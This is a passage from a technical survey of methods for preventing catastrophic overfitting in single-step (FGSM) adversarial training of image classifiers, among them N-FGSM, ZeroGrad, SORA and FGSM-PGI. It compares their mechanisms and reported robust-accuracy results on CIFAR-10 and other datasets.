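The rapid recovery supports the idea that collapsed weights lie close to robust ones. It also suggests that the flat path is a property of the FGSM loss, since training on PGD examples soon moves the weights back. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one epoch of retraining on clean examples also repaired the run, though the collapse tended to return.

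The detection rule compares each check only with the previous one, so it could miss a decline of a few points at a time. Pan's rule avoids this by comparing accuracy with the best value so far, but it checks only once per epoch.

### Training in a small subspace

Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, tried to prevent the collapse by limiting the directions in which the weights can move. They had noticed that the loss gradients of individual images with respect to the weights grew abruptly when training collapsed. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shortly before the collapse kept these gradients smaller and delayed it, but did not prevent it.

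Their method has two phases:

1. Train normally for a while, save the weights twice per epoch, and stop before any collapse. Then find the 80 directions that account for most of the variation among the saved weights.
2. Return to the first saved weights and train again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lies in those 80 directions.

If P is the matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the update in the second phase is

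w ← w − η · P(Pᵀg)

If the method keeps only the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, it changes a gradient of (1, 0) to 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the method blocks movement in almost every direction, including all those that early training did not use.

The table gives results at the end of training on CIFAR-10, tested at ε = 8/255. The times include both phases.

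| Training | Under 50-step PGD | Under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 200 epochs | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.6 |
| FGSM in the subspace | 47.88% | 43.89% | 1.0 |
| The same, trained at ε = 16/255 | 51.22% | 46.03% | 1.0 |
| PGD with ten steps, 200 epochs | 42.51% | 41.08% | 7.0 |

The comparison with PGD makes the subspace networks look better than they should, because robust overfitting had lowered the PGD network's final score. That network's best checkpoint reached 47.29% under AutoAttack, higher than either subspace network. The subspace also prevented most robust overfitting, which a repair aimed only at sudden collapse would not be expected to do. When Li and colleagues applied the subspace to PGD training, the gap between the best and final accuracy under 20-step PGD shrank from 8.17 points to 0.48.

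The main practical difficulty is that the first phase must save enough checkpoints before the collapse, which happens at an unpredictable time. If the phase ends too early, the saved weights do not give a good subspace.

Li and colleagues saw accuracy on clean training images fall sharply at the collapse, whereas Pan saw clean accuracy rise. Li's group used random-start FGSM and a different learning-rate schedule, and Pan recomputed the normalisation statistics before testing, so either the training or the measurement could explain the difference. Clean accuracy may therefore not always rise at the collapse.

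### Perturbing the early layers

Lin and colleagues studied collapsing networks layer by layer and traced the problem to the early layers. By adding random noise to the weights, they found that the loss became more sensitive to changes in the early layers first. The largest singular values of those layers' weights, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

Pan found the largest total change in the late layers, where eight groups of weights accounted for 58% of the squared change. The two findings are compatible because the late layers contain most of a ResNet-18's weights, so they can change more in total without becoming as sensitive. Restoring the groups that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so Pan resets the whole network.

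Lin and colleagues instead disturb the weights throughout training, so that the network cannot come to rely on a few large ones in the early layers. Their method, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation, uses one backward pass to compute both the FGSM perturbation of the image and a perturbation of each layer's weights that raises the loss. It then computes the loss with both perturbations in place and updates the weights from there. The size of the perturbation in layer l, as a fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector, is

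λ_l = β · (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^0.3)

where L is the number of layers and β sets the overall strength. With 17 layers and β = 0.05, the perturbation is 5% of the weights' length in the first layer, about 0.8% in the fifth and almost nothing in the last.

The perturbations stay in the weights and accumulate across updates. This accumulation matters because an earlier method that removes its weight perturbations after each update scored 0.00% under AutoAttack at ε = 16/255. Perturbing only the first layer also failed, and perturbing every layer equally lowered clean accuracy considerably.

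The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, averaged over three seeds.

| Budget | Random-start FGSM | With layer-aware perturbation | PGD with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 42.88% | 43.14% | 46.37% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 26.04% | 33.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 15.69% | 21.98% |
| 32/255 | 0.00% | 8.04% | 10.88% |

The method prevented the collapse at every budget but remained less robust than PGD training. It added only 7% to the time per epoch. It also prevented the collapse over 200 epochs at 8/255, reaching 36.17% accuracy under PGD-50-10, while the accuracy of ordinary random-start training fell to zero.

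Unlike Pan's resets, it doesn't need to detect the collapse or have a robust average to return to. Its weakness is its sensitivity to β, which allows the collapse if set too small and reduces clean accuracy if set too large. Lin and colleagues set β to 0.002 at a budget of 8/255 and to 0.3 at 32/255, a 150-fold difference, and used other values for other forms of FGSM training. Anyone working with a new budget or network would have to search for a suitable value, and the trial runs would use some of the time that single-step training saves.

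## Do random noise and smaller steps prevent it?

Random noise and smaller steps both prevent catastrophic overfitting at moderate perturbation budgets, and most versions add almost no computation. The simplest versions stop working on CIFAR-10 just above the usual budget of 8/255. Stronger noise works at larger budgets, but researchers disagree about why, and it has failed at 8/255 on a collection of medical images.

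### Random-start FGSM

The random-start method of Wong and colleagues, usually abbreviated FGSM-RS, works as follows for each training image x:

1. Draw each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Replace δ by δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Clip each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Update the weights using x + δ.

Drawing the noise takes almost no time, so the method is as fast as plain FGSM training.

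Whether the method works depends on the step size α. Wong and colleagues tried steps from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-50-10 rose from 44.01% at a step of 8/255 to 46.06% at 10/255, but every step above 11/255 led to collapse, and accuracy was 0.00% at 16/255. Because a step of 16/255 is twice ε, clipping sets every pixel change to exactly −ε or ε, whatever the initial noise. The noise then affects only where the gradient is computed.

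The kind of noise matters too. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by ε/2, then took an FGSM step of the same size. Wong and colleagues compared this version with theirs on MNIST, using ten random seeds and a budget of 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Random start | Step size | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down by ε/2 | ε/2 | 34.58% | 36.06 |
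| Up or down by ε/2 | ε | 26.53% | 32.48 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε/2 | 72.92% | 10.40 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε | 86.21% | 0.75 |

The older version's result depended heavily on the seed, as its large standard deviations show. Spreading the noise over the whole budget brought most of the improvement, and the larger step helped only when combined with this change.

### Variety or shorter perturbations?

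Wong and colleagues suggested that the noise helps by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes each pixel value by −ε or ε, and the 2017 version changes it by −ε, 0 or ε, so a network might learn to resist only those changes. In support of this idea, PGD perturbations of a collapsed network lay mostly between 0 and ±ε, whereas those of a robust network lay closer to ±ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by removing the variety from PGD training. They ran the usual ten-step attack, then moved the perturbation to a corner of the budget by setting every entry to −ε or ε. The network never trained on anything in between, yet it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety is therefore unnecessary when the attack is strong enough to find a harmful corner. It might still help a single-step attack, which has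 no other way of reaching a hidden peak in the loss.

Their own explanation was that noise followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter. Consider a pixel value that starts with noise u and moves up by α. After clipping, its change is u + α or ε, whichever is smaller. Averaging the square of this change over the noise gives

average of δᵢ² = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

Their lemma uses this average to bound the expected Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The bound is the square root of the average times √d, where d is the number of pixel values. At the recommended step of 1.25ε, the average is

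(0.333 + 0.781 − 0.326) · ε² = 0.789ε²

Its square root is 0.888ε, or about 7.1/255 per pixel value when ε = 8/255, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by the full 8/255. At a step of 2ε, the formula gives exactly ε², so the perturbation is no longer smaller than plain FGSM's. FGSM-RS also collapsed at that step size.

For a smooth loss, the error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so shortening the perturbation modestly can make the attack noticeably more accurate.

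If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no noise should do as well as FGSM-RS. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it did. It reached 45.35% robust accuracy and FGSM-RS reached 45.60%, a difference within the variation between runs. FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached only 36.35%. All three results come from training with early stopping, so they show how robust the networks became before any collapse, not how often they collapsed.

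Shortening the perturbation has limited benefit. FGSM-RS raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy at 16/255 was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Reducing the step further can prevent the collapse, but the network then trains on perturbations smaller than the ones it must resist.

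### N-FGSM: more noise and longer perturbations

Two years later, a method that uses longer perturbations cast doubt on this explanation. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treated the noise as a change to the training image instead of a part of the attack. The noise therefore no longer had to stay within the budget. Their method, N-FGSM, has three steps:

1. Add noise to the image, with each entry uniform between −k and k. The default is k = 2ε.
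2. Take an FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image.
3. Train on the result without clipping it to the budget around the original image.

A pixel value can now move by up to 3ε, or 24/255 at the customary budget. If the direction of the step is independent of the noise, the average squared change is

k²/3 + ε² = 4ε²/3 + ε² = 7ε²/3

The square root is about 1.53ε, or 12.2/255 per pixel value. N-FGSM perturbations are therefore about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM, but they don't cause the collapse that plain FGSM causes. The length explanation also fails if the perturbation is measured from the noisy image, where the network computes the gradient, because each pixel value then moves by ε, exactly as in plain FGSM.

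de Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the step separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Noise range k | Step of 6/255 | Step of 8/255 | Step of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| 16/255 | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

With 4/255 noise and an 8/255 step, training stayed robust, even though the formula above gives perturbations about 4% longer than those of plain FGSM. With the same noise, a step of 10/255 led to collapse. Doubling the noise to 8/255 prevented this, but raising the step to 12/255 caused a collapse again. So Andriushchenko and Flammarion were right that longer steps increase the risk, but noise must also reduce it in some way other than by shortening the perturbation.

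Larger steps, however, reduce clean accuracy. With the default noise, increasing the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised robust accuracy by about 1.7 points but lowered clean accuracy from 80.58% to 76.49%. Stronger noise alone reduced clean accuracy much less, since random changes raise the loss far less than adversarial ones.

When the noise was strong, clipping often cut off much of the FGSM step. This left the perturbation closer to pure noise and made the network less robust.

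### How far N-FGSM works

N-FGSM takes the same number of passes as FGSM-RS but prevents catastrophic overfitting at much larger perturbation budgets. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50-10, averaged over three seeds.

| Budget | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | PGD with two steps | PGD with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.08% | 48.12% | 49.58% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 41.56% | 43.30% | 45.02% |
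| 12/255 | 0.00% | 36.43% | 38.13% | 39.93% |
| 14/255 | 0.00% | 32.11% | 22.89% | 36.02% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 27.67% | 9.60% | 32.22% |

Two-step PGD training was more robust than N-FGSM up to 12/255, but some of its runs collapsed at 14/255 and 16/255. N-FGSM did not collapse even at 24/255, where it reached 15.3% robust accuracy and 40.2% clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 44.36% at 8/255 and 19.00% at 16/255. Evaluation with PGD had overstated its robustness at 16/255 by nearly nine points, although the network had not collapsed.

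On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12%, FGSM-RS 16.49% and plain FGSM 0.08%. N-FGSM's small lead over FGSM-RS came after some tuning: de Jorge and colleagues used a step of 4/255 and a learning-rate schedule they had found by accident while debugging. They also tried that schedule on the other two methods, but it did not help.

The default noise did not suit every setting. SVHN at 12/255 needed noise of 3ε, and a wider network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 needed 4ε. For that network on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, reducing the step size worked better than adding noise. N-FGSM also does not prevent robust overfitting. Over a long training schedule, it avoided catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end.

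### Noise as a simpler form of gradient alignment

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign, the penalty that keeps gradient alignment high. GradAlign works at 16/255 but makes training several times slower, so they removed its parts one at a time to see which were essential.

They began by comparing outputs instead of gradients. This version, LogitAlign, attacks both the clean image and a noisy copy of it, then penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two. It was slightly more robust than GradAlign and took about half the time. They then dropped the penalty and trained on a weighted combination of the two losses:

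(1 − λ) · (loss on the attacked clean image) + λ · (loss on the attacked noisy image)

Raising λ made collapse less likely, and λ = 1 worked about as well as LogitAlign. At λ = 1, training no longer uses the clean image, leaving only FGSM training on noisy images, a method called NoiseAug.

NoiseAug adds almost no computation. Its robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 48.16% at ε = 8/255 and 29.40% at 16/255, where its AutoAttack score was 21.24%. Adding a random start to the attack lowered robust accuracy to 46.36% at 8/255 and 25.84% at 16/255, but raised clean accuracy. Like N-FGSM, the method separates the noise from the attack so that the FGSM step keeps its full size.

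Niu and colleagues also tested whether other ways of varying the training images would prevent catastrophic overfitting. Cutout hides part of each image, Mixup blends pairs of images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. With each method, FGSM training at 16/255 ended at 0.00% robust accuracy. Small pixel-level noise must therefore have an effect that these larger changes lack.

Both groups attribute the effect to local linearity. de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around an image after training and found a nearly flat, tilted surface for N-FGSM and a distorted one for FGSM and FGSM-RS. They cited older theory in which training with noise penalizes abrupt changes in a network's output. This mechanism is plausible, but the plots alone can't confirm it, because any network that avoids collapse should have a fairly linear loss. Nobody has derived how much noise a given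 budget or dataset requires, so researchers have to find exceptions to the 2ε default by trial and error.

### Leaving out unreliable pixels

*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) argues that gradient entries close to zero cause the collapse. A small change in the weights can flip the sign of such an entry, and plain FGSM then moves that pixel value to the opposite edge of the budget. Many such flips would suddenly change the training examples and could cause a large weight update.

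They observed that the perturbations of the same images and some of the network's weights changed abruptly during a collapse. The perturbations did not jump when training ignored the smallest 35% of gradient entries. These results fit their argument but do not establish the cause, since a curved loss would also make gradient signs unstable. Their mathematical argument is weaker because it relies on a derivative that FGSM training never uses. The derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights becomes infinite where a gradient entry is zero, but FGSM training treats the perturbation as fixed.

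They proposed two remedies:

- ZeroGrad starts from random noise and takes a step of 2ε, but skips the share q of pixel values with the smallest gradient entries. Those values keep their noise.
- MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starts. It moves a pixel value by ε only if all three gradients have the same sign there, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

With q = 0.35, ZeroGrad skips about 1,075 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with training times for 30 epochs in half precision.

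| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 81.61% | 47.55% | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 81.38% | 47.85% | 43.9 |
| PGD with two steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 33.8 |
| PGD with ten steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 124.2 |

ZeroGrad is as fast as FGSM-RS, but under AutoAttack its advantage shrank from about 2.5 points to 0.3 (43.48% compared with 43.21%). MultiGrad took longer than two-step PGD training and was slightly less robust. MultiGrad can run its three gradient computations in parallel on separate GPUs, which PGD can't do because each step depends on the previous one.

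#### Is this only another way to shorten the perturbation?

Skipping pixel values makes the perturbation smaller, so Golgooni and colleagues compared their methods with FGSM-RS at a reduced step. With a step of 8/255, FGSM-RS had a smaller average perturbation than either of their methods but reached only 45.44% robust accuracy, and no other step size matched their results. The comparison shows that choosing which pixels to move makes training more effective. But FGSM-RS did not collapse at 8/255 either, so the choice of pixels may prevent collapse only by making the perturbation smaller.

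A calculation like the one in the lemma gives ZeroGrad's perturbations an average size of about 7.0/255 per pixel value, close to FGSM-RS's 7.1/255. On CIFAR-100, however, FGSM-RS with its recommended step collapsed at 8/255, while ZeroGrad with q = 0.45 reached 25.08%. The larger q shortens the perturbation further, so this result still doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

*SORA* gives another explanation of ZeroGrad, based on curvature. If, for example, a full step on one pixel value changes the loss by its gradient entry minus 2, an entry of 4 raises the loss by 2, but an entry of 1 lowers it by 1. Small entries are therefore the most likely to make the attack lower the loss, and ZeroGrad leaves them out. The right cutoff depends on the curvature, which differs between networks and datasets and changes during training.

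ZeroGrad required q = 0.7 on SVHN, which Golgooni and colleagues attribute to the large share of background in its pictures. Wider networks and longer training also required higher values. In the later tests by de Jorge and colleagues, who chose q separately for each budget, ZeroGrad avoided collapse at every budget but reached only 13.06% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. MultiGrad avoided collapse up to 12/255. Its averages and standard deviations at larger budgets imply that two of three runs collapsed at 14/255 and one of three at 16/255.

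### A step size for each image

Large steps cause collapse more readily with some training images than with others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports an experiment that ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of their loss gradient during a stable FGSM-RS run. New networks were then trained for the same number of updates on only the images with the smallest gradients or only those with the largest. None of these networks collapsed with a step of 10/255. As the step grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

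The paper's method, ATAS, therefore gives each image its own step size, based on a running average v of its squared gradient length:

v ← βv + (1 − β) · ‖g‖²

α = γ / (c + √v)

The recommended settings for CIFAR are β = 0.5, c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε. At ε = 8/255, an image with √v = 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, one with √v = 0.03 gets 4/255, and one with a gradient close to zero gets nearly 16/255. The attack already computes the gradient, so ATAS needs no extra passes through the network. It starts each attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch, because a small step from a fresh random start would leave the perturbation weak.

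In a test with random starts, training with ATAS's adaptive steps, which averaged 10.8/255, did not collapse, while training with FGSM-RS at a fixed step size collapsed. This is further evidence that average step size is not the most important factor. ATAS shortens the steps only for images where a long step is risky, and it can lengthen them for the rest.

The paper reports that ATAS prevented collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at several budgets. It also proves that adaptive steps speed up convergence, but the proof assumes a much simpler objective than a deep network's. In 2026, *SORA* compared eleven older single-step methods, including ATAS, with settings mostly fixed in advance. None of the eleven kept up with the best method on every dataset and network.

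### Overfitting to a fixed step size

*SORA* revived the idea that varying the attack matters. It describes the collapse as "epsilon overfitting", in which a network that always faces a large step of the same size can learn to lower the loss only where that step lands. In the one-dimensional example with a loss increase of 4d(1 − d), a full step from the clean image misses the peak at d = 0.5. From a noisy start at d = −0.5, the same step lands on the peak, so training penalises the high loss there.

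The paper attributes N-FGSM's success to more varied training examples. Doubling the range of the noise in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image multiplies the volume of possible starting points by 2³⁰⁷², and without clipping, that variety remains in the training examples. But volume is a poor measure of useful variety, since most of those points differ only in noise that has little effect on the loss.

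De Jorge and colleagues give the idea better support with a simple baseline that multiplies each FGSM-RS perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. It prevented collapse at every budget they tried and produced more robust networks than the method of Kim and colleagues, which searches for a suitable perturbation length. But the random factors also shorten the perturbation, so the result also fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation.

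#### How SORA chooses the step

SORA, the training method that the paper proposes, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. It uses the same two gradients as PertAlign: g at the start of the FGSM step and g′ at the attacked image. From these it computes

r = (sign(g) · g′) / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and r = 1. If the loss follows a downward-bending parabola along the step, the peak lies at a step size of

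α* = α / (1 − r)

In the one-dimensional example, the slope falls from 4 at the clean input to 2 at d = 0.25, so r = 0.5 and α* = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, exactly where the peak is.

An actual network's loss is not a parabola, so SORA uses a more cautious version of the formula. It replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, averages r over recent batches and never lets α* exceed 2ε. Training then repeats these steps:

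1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image and compute g.
2. Move each pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign, by a random amount between 0 and α*. Keep the pixel values valid, but do not clip the perturbation to the budget.
3. Update the weights. Extend the same backward pass to the input to obtain g′.
4. Update the average of r and use it to set α* for the next batch.

At ε = 8/255, the step size α* stays at its maximum of 16/255 while the running average of r is above about 0.68. If the average falls to zero, α* drops to about 5/255. Each new batch contributes 5% of the average, so the step size can adjust within a few dozen batches. The adjustment adds almost no computation.

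#### Does the variety or the step size matter more?

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run, so adaptation contributed little, and the random step sizes, noise and lack of clipping must account for most of the result. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, SORA kept adjusting the step. The table shows the results when *SORA* removed or restricted parts of the method on PathMNIST.

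| Training on PathMNIST | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes for each pixel value | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With clamped step sizes | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the rule for α* | 89.93% | 17.23% |

Removing the random step sizes lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while removing the rule for α* lowered it by 28. The random start may still have supplied some variety, but these results suggest that adapting to curvature matters more than simply varying the perturbation.

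N-FGSM's result on PathMNIST supports the same conclusion. It uses stronger noise than SORA, yet at 8/255 it scored 1.90% under AutoAttack, compared with SORA's 35.54%. For several competing methods, a search found either no settings that worked well on PathMNIST or only settings that did markedly worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. SORA used the same settings on all six datasets in the paper and did not collapse on any of them. Most of those tests used a budget of 8/255, where N-FGSM also works on CIFAR-10, so they provide less evidence about the larger budgets at which FGSM-RS and MultiGrad fail.

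## Do better starting points for the attack prevent it?

Starting the single gradient step from an earlier perturbation can prevent catastrophic overfitting at a budget of 8/255. Methods that do this usually also penalise changes in the network's output, and the penalty adds more robustness than the starting point does. Training can still collapse on larger networks and at larger budgets, even with both the starting point and the penalty.

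### Why an informed start might help

In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked how often the training attack fooled the network over 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. The success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 for plain FGSM and at epoch 74 for FGSM-RS, and accuracy against PGD attacks fell to zero at the same points. Two-step PGD training did not collapse. Its second step is an FGSM step that starts from a perturbation already aimed at fooling the network, so Jia and colleagues looked for a way to get such a starting perturbation without computing an extra gradient.

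A year earlier, *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) used a second network to generate the attack's starting point from the image and its loss gradient. Jia and colleagues instead reuse perturbations that training has already produced. A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), traces the idea to transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others. Here, the perturbation is made for the network at one point in training and reused on the same network slightly later.

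### FGSM-PGI: reusing earlier perturbations

Jia and colleagues' method, FGSM-PGI (prior-guided initialisation), replaces the random noise of FGSM-RS with a stored perturbation δ_old:

δ_new = clip( δ_old + α · sign(∇L(x + δ_old)) )

The method has three versions, which store different things:

- FGSM-BP stores the perturbations from the previous batch. Batches are random, so these perturbations come from other images.
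- FGSM-EP stores each image's own perturbation from the previous epoch. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072 values, or about 614 MB in single precision.
- FGSM-MEP also stores a running sum of each image's gradient signs, m ← μm + sign(g), which doubles the storage. It trains on δ_new as above but uses the sign of m to compute the next start.

The momentum in FGSM-MEP has almost no effect at the recommended μ = 0.3. Past gradients can contribute at most 0.3 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43, to an entry of m, while the newest gradient contributes 1. The sign of m therefore always matches that of the newest gradient, unless that gradient is exactly zero, so the published formulas make FGSM-MEP and FGSM-EP the same method at this setting. Any difference between their results must come from chance or from code details that the formulas leave out.

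All three versions add a penalty to the training loss:

L(x + δ_new) + λ · ‖f(x + δ_new) − f(x + δ_old)‖²

Here f is the network's output and λ is 10. The penalty discourages changes in this output between the start and end of the step.

### Is it the start or the penalty?

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with and without the penalty. They also combined the penalty with an ordinary random start to separate its effect from that of the starting point. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training.

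| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 42.08% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 42.84% | 46.83% |
| Momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.26% | 49.00% |

Either the informed starts or the penalty alone was enough to prevent the collapse. The penalty added 4.0 to 5.7 points when combined with informed starts, more than the 0.0 to 2.2 points that informed starts added when the penalty was already in place. But the penalty also lengthened training from 51 to 73 minutes and, in FGSM-MEP, lowered clean accuracy from 86.61% to 81.72%.

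Other results also suggest that the starting point is the less important part. In 2020, Wong and colleagues tried starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation, but random noise did slightly better in their shorter training runs. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* compared several starting points and chose random noise of half the perturbation budget, because it gave comparable robustness with less computation.

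Jia and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the informed start, but it doesn't apply to actual training. They bound the expected Euclidean length of the perturbation by ε/√n, where n is the number of pixel values, and conclude that their attack converges faster than one started from random noise. For a CIFAR-10 image the bound is about 0.018ε, but changing a single pixel value by ε already gives a perturbation of length ε. They assume that the whole step has a Euclidean length of at most ε, whereas an unclipped FGSM step of size ε has a length of about 55ε.

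On ImageNet, storing a perturbation for every image would take roughly 770 GB at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, so Jia and colleagues tested only FGSM-BP there. At 8/255, it reached 14.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.00%. At 2/255 and 4/255, where FGSM-RS did not collapse, FGSM-BP was ahead by only 0.4 and 2.3 points. All of the FGSM-BP runs also used the penalty, so the ImageNet results do not separate its effect from that of the starting point.

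### FGSM-UAP: sharing a start between images

Training normally crops and flips each image at random, so a perturbation stored in one epoch no longer lines up with the image in the next. In *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), Pan, Li and Yao tested the effect of this mismatch by applying perturbations computed for original CIFAR-10 images to cropped and flipped copies. FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect, but those stored by FGSM-PGI fooled the network about as often on the copies as on the originals. Pan and colleagues concluded that FGSM-PGI stores a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which works on many inputs, here all the altered versions of one image.

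If the start doesn't have to fit an exact picture, different images can share it. FGSM-UAP keeps a small set of shared perturbations and updates the chosen one, u, as follows:

1. Compute g = sign(∇L(x + u)).
2. Train on x + ε · g, with the same output penalty as FGSM-PGI and λ = 10.
3. Update the momentum, m ← μm + g, and then the shared perturbation, u ← clip(u + α · sign(m)).

The start u determines where the method measures the gradient. It also enters the penalty, which compares the network's outputs for x + u and x + ε · g. The training perturbation in step 2 does not include u.

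The simplest variant uses one perturbation for the whole dataset, and the second uses one per class. The third chooses a perturbation based on the image's features. It feeds the output of the main network's second-to-last layer into a small two-layer network and selects the perturbation using the most active unit in that network's first layer. This takes an extra forward pass. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training with ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs.

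| Method | Stored perturbations | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 50,000 | 48.76% |
| FGSM-UAP, one for all images | 1 | 48.45% |
| FGSM-UAP, one per class | 10 | 48.74% |
| FGSM-UAP, chosen by features | 50 | 49.19% |

Using one stored perturbation instead of 50,000 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, so information about the individual image contributes very little. Raising the perturbation's size from 8/255 to 16/255 improved AutoAttack accuracy only marginally.

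These experiments cannot show that the shared start prevents the collapse, because every variant also used the penalty. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the penalty prevented the collapse at this budget even when the attack started from random noise. Testing FGSM-UAP without the penalty would show whether the shared start is enough by itself, but Pan and colleagues do not report such a test.

In Pan and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet, the shared starts scored 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than FGSM-PGI under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. However, the FGSM-PGI scores exactly match those Jia and colleagues had already published. Pan and colleagues trained their own method with weight averaging, which may account for the difference.

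### When the stored start fails

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255. FGSM-RS collapsed in all ten runs and FGSM-MEP in six of ten. In the FGSM-MEP run they report in full, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 18.34% at the best checkpoint to 1.49% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 43.42% to 72.96%.

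The one-dimensional example, in which the perturbation raises the loss by 4d(1 − d), suggests how a stored start and the penalty can fail together. A full step from the clean input lands at d = 1. If the next epoch starts there, the slope is −4 and a full step leads back to d = 0. As long as the loss keeps this shape, training alternates between two points of equal loss and never reaches the peak at d = 0.5. A penalty on the difference between the two points doesn't detect the peak either. A shorter step or some added noise would break the cycle.

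### FGSM-PCO: mixing old and new examples

Wang and colleagues proposed FGSM-PCO to correct the attack when it starts to fail. The method stores the adversarial example x_old from the previous epoch for every training image, and takes an FGSM step from it. It then measures p, the probability that the network assigns to the true class after that step, and trains on the mixture

x_train = p · x_old + (1 − p) · (x_old + 2ε · sign(g))

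A high p means the new attack has failed, so the mixture stays closer to the old example. Wang and colleagues reason that the old example is still effective in this case.

Multiplying out the formula gives another way to understand the method:

x_train = x_old + 2(1 − p) · ε · sign(g)

The mixture is therefore a single step of adjustable length. The step has the usual size ε when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.5, and shrinks to 0.2ε when that probability is 0.9. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that steps of about a fifth of the full length often fool a collapsed network when full steps do not, so the adjustable length may explain part of the method's success. The old examples also seem to matter, because mixing the new examples with clean images gave worse results.

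The published formulas don't include clipping, but an implementation has to add it because the stored perturbation could otherwise grow by up to ε every epoch.

The extra loss term, with β = 10, is

β · ( ‖f(x_new) − f(x_old)‖² − ‖f(x_train) − f(x_new)‖² )

where x_new is x_old after a step of size ε. Wang and colleagues say that they want the output for the mixture to agree with the outputs for both the old and the new example. The minus sign does the opposite for the new example, since it rewards a difference, so either the formula or the explanation contains a mistake.

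#### What each part contributes

The conference version of the paper, *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting*, includes an ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. The experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the table gives accuracy under PGD-10.

| Parts of the method in use | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.74% | 48.42% |
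| Mixing in fixed proportions | 39.91% | 10.18% |
| Mixing in fixed proportions, with the loss term | 54.27% | 53.56% |
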